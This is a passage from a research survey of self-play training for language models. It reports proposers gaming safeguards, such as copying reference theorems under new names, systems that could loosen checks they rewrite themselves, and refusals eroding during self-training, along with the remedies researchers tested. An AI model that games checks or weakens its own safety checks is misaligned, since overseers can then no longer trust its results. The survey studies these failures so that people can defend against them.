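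The main test changed only the proposer's reward in Absolute Zero, using a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The reference was 32 mathematics problems with human-written solutions, which the proposer never saw. Over three runs of each version, CompassPlay averaged 58.4 in coding against 56.9 for the difficulty reward, and 50.4 in mathematics against 47.7. The coding difference is about three and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. The mathematics difference is only one and a half times its standard error, although the reference problems were mathematical.

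Computing the gradients raised the computing time for a run from 71 to 95 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour). With compute held equal at 69 GPU-hours, the lead shrank to 1.0 points in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

Measuring progress directly would take even more compute. SOAR, a method that trains a copy of the solver on each group of problems and then tests it, needed 16 small training runs for every step. *CompassPlay* reports that 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours and left the model worse than when it started. This was a single run of a rebuilt version of SOAR with several changes, so it is better evidence of how much compute SOAR needs than of how accurate it is.

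The clearest example of a proposer exploiting a safeguard is the copying in the Lean experiments, which occurred in a version of CompassPlay whose proposer could see its reference theorem. The remedy was to multiply the reward by 1 minus the overlap in wording between the new theorem and the reference theorem. At around iteration 40, this cut the share of theorems that were copies of the reference with different names from 77.5% to 1.0%.

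The repaired version took 93 iterations to prove as many target theorems as the version rewarded for difficulty proved in 150, using 40% less computing time. But by iteration 150 it had proved only 21 more theorems (2,031 against 2,010), and each version was run only once. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding difficulty, so the gradients contributed to the repaired version's performance.

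A penalty on shared wording may not work for long, since R-Zero's proposer got around a similar one. Hiding the reference problems, as in the coding version, seems safer. Even then, the reward can only favour what the reference problems contain. A reward based on the 32 mathematics problems did not discourage exercises that also weaken refusals.

### Checks that the system helps to write

*Skill Self-Play* guides its proposer with a library of "skills". Each skill describes one type of task and includes instructions, examples and small programs that check whether a problem is well formed. A problem written from a skill must pass three tests before it earns any reward:

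- It has the required format.
- It passes the skill's own checks.
- The solver's most common answer matches the answer the proposer supplied.

Half of the training problems come from skills. The proposer writes the other half freely, without the skill's checks.

A copy of the starting model revises skills in the library that led to invalid problems and writes about 20 new skills per round from promising free problems. The system retires skills whose problems earn too little.

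The developers compared this with unguided self-play, which filters problems but has no skills. The test was tool calling, in which a model has to pick the right software function and fill in its inputs:

| Starting model | Before | Unguided | Skill Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 60.2 | 64.1 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 22.2 | 59.0 | 64.5 |
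| Granite-4.1-3B | 57.2 | 58.2 | 62.5 |

The very large gain for Ministral-3-8B is weak evidence of better reasoning. The model initially got the required format wrong and could hardly write a valid task without help, so unguided training had almost no valid tasks to learn from. For the other four models, skills added between 1.2 and 5.5 points.

With the first model, freezing the library at its starting state cut the final score to 64.4, almost the same as with no skills. So nearly all of the benefit came from the part of the safeguard that the system rewrites. This is a safety concern because the rewriting could also weaken the checks. The system is less likely to retire a skill with lax checks, since more of that skill's problems get through and earn reward. *Skill Self-Play* doesn't report that this happened. Researchers could test whether the checks had become more lenient by saving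 the discarded and surviving checks from each round and running both on a fixed set of flawed problems.

The third test relies on the solver's majority answer, so it will not catch a mistake that the proposer and solver share.

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* checks problems with commercial optimisation software, which the training loop can't change. The proposer writes planning problems, such as how to schedule deliveries at the lowest cost, both as equations and in words. The software then solves the equations, and the proposer gets no reward for a problem with no solution. The reward is based on the structure of the problem, such as how many variables matter and how closely the constraints are linked. The developers report that this worked better than a reward based on the solve rate.

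This check can also fail, because the software solves the equations while the solver is given only the description in words. If the description omits a constraint, the reference answer is wrong for the problem as described.

### A judge that trains alongside the solver

Essays and travel plans have no answer key, so a system that practises on them needs a judge. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) starts with an off-the-shelf reward model as the judge, already trained to predict which answers people prefer. The solver's reward is the judge's score, and the proposer's reward is higher when the solver scores badly. The "zero data" in the paper's title therefore doesn't count the data used to train that reward model.

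A fixed judge may stop being useful once the solver's answers are better than it can tell apart, so J-Zero trains the judge as well. If the judge learned from its own scores, it would reinforce its own mistakes. Chu and colleagues instead use pairs of answers for which they assume one is better because of how the system produced it:

- The solver's answer should beat the proposer's answer to the same question, because only the solver trains to answer well.
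- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should beat one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

They tested both assumptions by having Claude Opus 4.8, a model from outside the loop, pick the better answer in each pair. It picked the solver's answer over the proposer's 87.9% of the time in the first round, falling to about 66% as the questions got harder. It picked the assembled answers only 21.1% of the time in the first round and less than half the time until the fourth. After that, the figure rose to between 70% and 80%. The judge trained on equal numbers of the two kinds of pair, so by this measure about 55% of its training labels were right in the first round, barely better than chance.

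J-Zero improved anyway, and kept improving for ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked after two in the same tests. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the results were:

| Version | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Most of the improvement remained when the judge was frozen, so the outside reward model contributed more than the training it received in the loop. The version with the frozen judge kept pace with the trained one for three rounds and then levelled off. This fits the outside check, in which the labels on the assembled answers became mostly right in the fourth round. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained much less, rising from 44.1 to 46.0 on checkable tasks and from 17.0 to 17.3 on open-ended ones.

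The main danger is that the judge learns to recognise how an answer was made instead of how good it is. For example, if assembled answers tend to have more headings, the solver could raise its score by adding headings. Chu and colleagues tested the judge on RM-Bench, a separate benchmark in which the better answer in the hardest pairs is written in the plainer style. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, which is good evidence that the judge was not increasingly favouring polished style. The result doesn't rule out other shortcuts, especially since the solver had only ten rounds in which to find them.

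### Repairing and protecting refusals

Three studies tested remedies for lost safety. Shao and colleagues gave Absolute Zero's 7B base version some extra safety training after its self-training. They also tried adding safety instructions to agents that change their notes or their workflow, meaning the order in which they generate and combine answers:

| What had changed | Measure | Before | After | With remedy |
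|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | Safe answers on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Notes | Refusals on RedCode-Gen | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals on RedCode-Gen | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The extra training recovered 13 of the 18 HarmBench answers the model had lost, but with only 400 requests, an improvement that small could be chance. The remedy for the notes was to tell the agent to treat them as references and decide for itself, and the remedy for the workflow was an instruction to consider safety when combining answers. Both instructions helped, but neither came close to restoring the original behaviour.

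An instruction worked better for agents that download tools from the internet. When asked to assess a project's safety before using it, Qwen3-235B refused 69.0% of projects with hidden malicious code, up from 7.3% without the instruction. Shao and colleagues also propose scanning the tools that agents write for themselves, but they didn't test this.

*SEABench* tests a monitor that reads the reasoning of agents that improve without retraining. The problem is substantial, as these self-evolving agents had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts, compared with 833 for the unchanged agents, though the attempts are not a representative sample.

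Liu and colleagues, who found that instruction-trained models refused fewer harmful requests after training with Absolute Zero, tried to prevent this loss during training. They first broke each model's internal activity into simpler features, then used 1,429 harmful prompts to identify the less than 2% of features that contributed most to refusals. During self-training, their method penalises the model for changing the activity of those features but not the others.

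With the penalty, the refusal rate stayed above 95%, compared with roughly 70% to 75% without it, and the models' reasoning improved by about as much either way. The result also held for a larger model and for runs of up to 5,000 steps. Using a separate safety reward instead preserved fewer refusals and reduced the gains in reasoning.

This is the strongest result for any of the safety remedies, but the models also refused up to 18% of harmless requests. The paper gives the penalty strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. The larger value is more likely correct, because in a test on one model even 0.5 kept refusals at only about 90%.

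The chosen features account for only part of a model's tendency to refuse. Switching them off completely in a Llama model cut refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%. A model could in principle keep these features active and still learn to comply. Absolute Zero's puzzles don't directly reward this, so the experiments are a fairly easy test.

### Proposers that learn to pass the check

Of the methods for improving the curriculum, only J-Zero has a reported safety result. Its judge ranked safe answers above unsafe ones about as well after training as before. A better curriculum could still make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Running HarmBench on a model before and after training with R-Few or SPICE would be an easy first step.

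The tests also mostly leave out what happens when a proposer adapts to the safeguard. That depends partly on what it can see and on whether the loop can change the safeguard:

| System | What comes from outside | Does the proposer see it? | Does the loop change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Few | Human problems | Yes, up to five at a time | No |
| SPICE | Documents | Yes, one passage at a time | No |
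| CompassPlay, coding version | 32 problems with solutions | No | No, but their gradient changes as the solver learns |
| Skill Self-Play | Starting skills and their checks | Yes | Yes |
| J-Zero | A trained judge | No, only its scores affect it | Yes |

CompassPlay's developers found copying because they counted it. The number of theorems proved gave no sign of it.

Researchers could test each safeguard directly by training a proposer to defeat it. They could reward the proposer for problems that pass the check but that a separate panel of people or models judges worthless, such as reworded examples, trivia from documents or simple sums hidden in long stories. The number of training steps it needed would measure how hard the safeguard is to beat. If a small model succeeded in 50 steps, an ordinary proposer might learn to beat the safeguard by accident in a long run. Failure after thousands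 of steps would be a better reason to trust the safeguard than a gain of 2 or 3 points on a benchmark.
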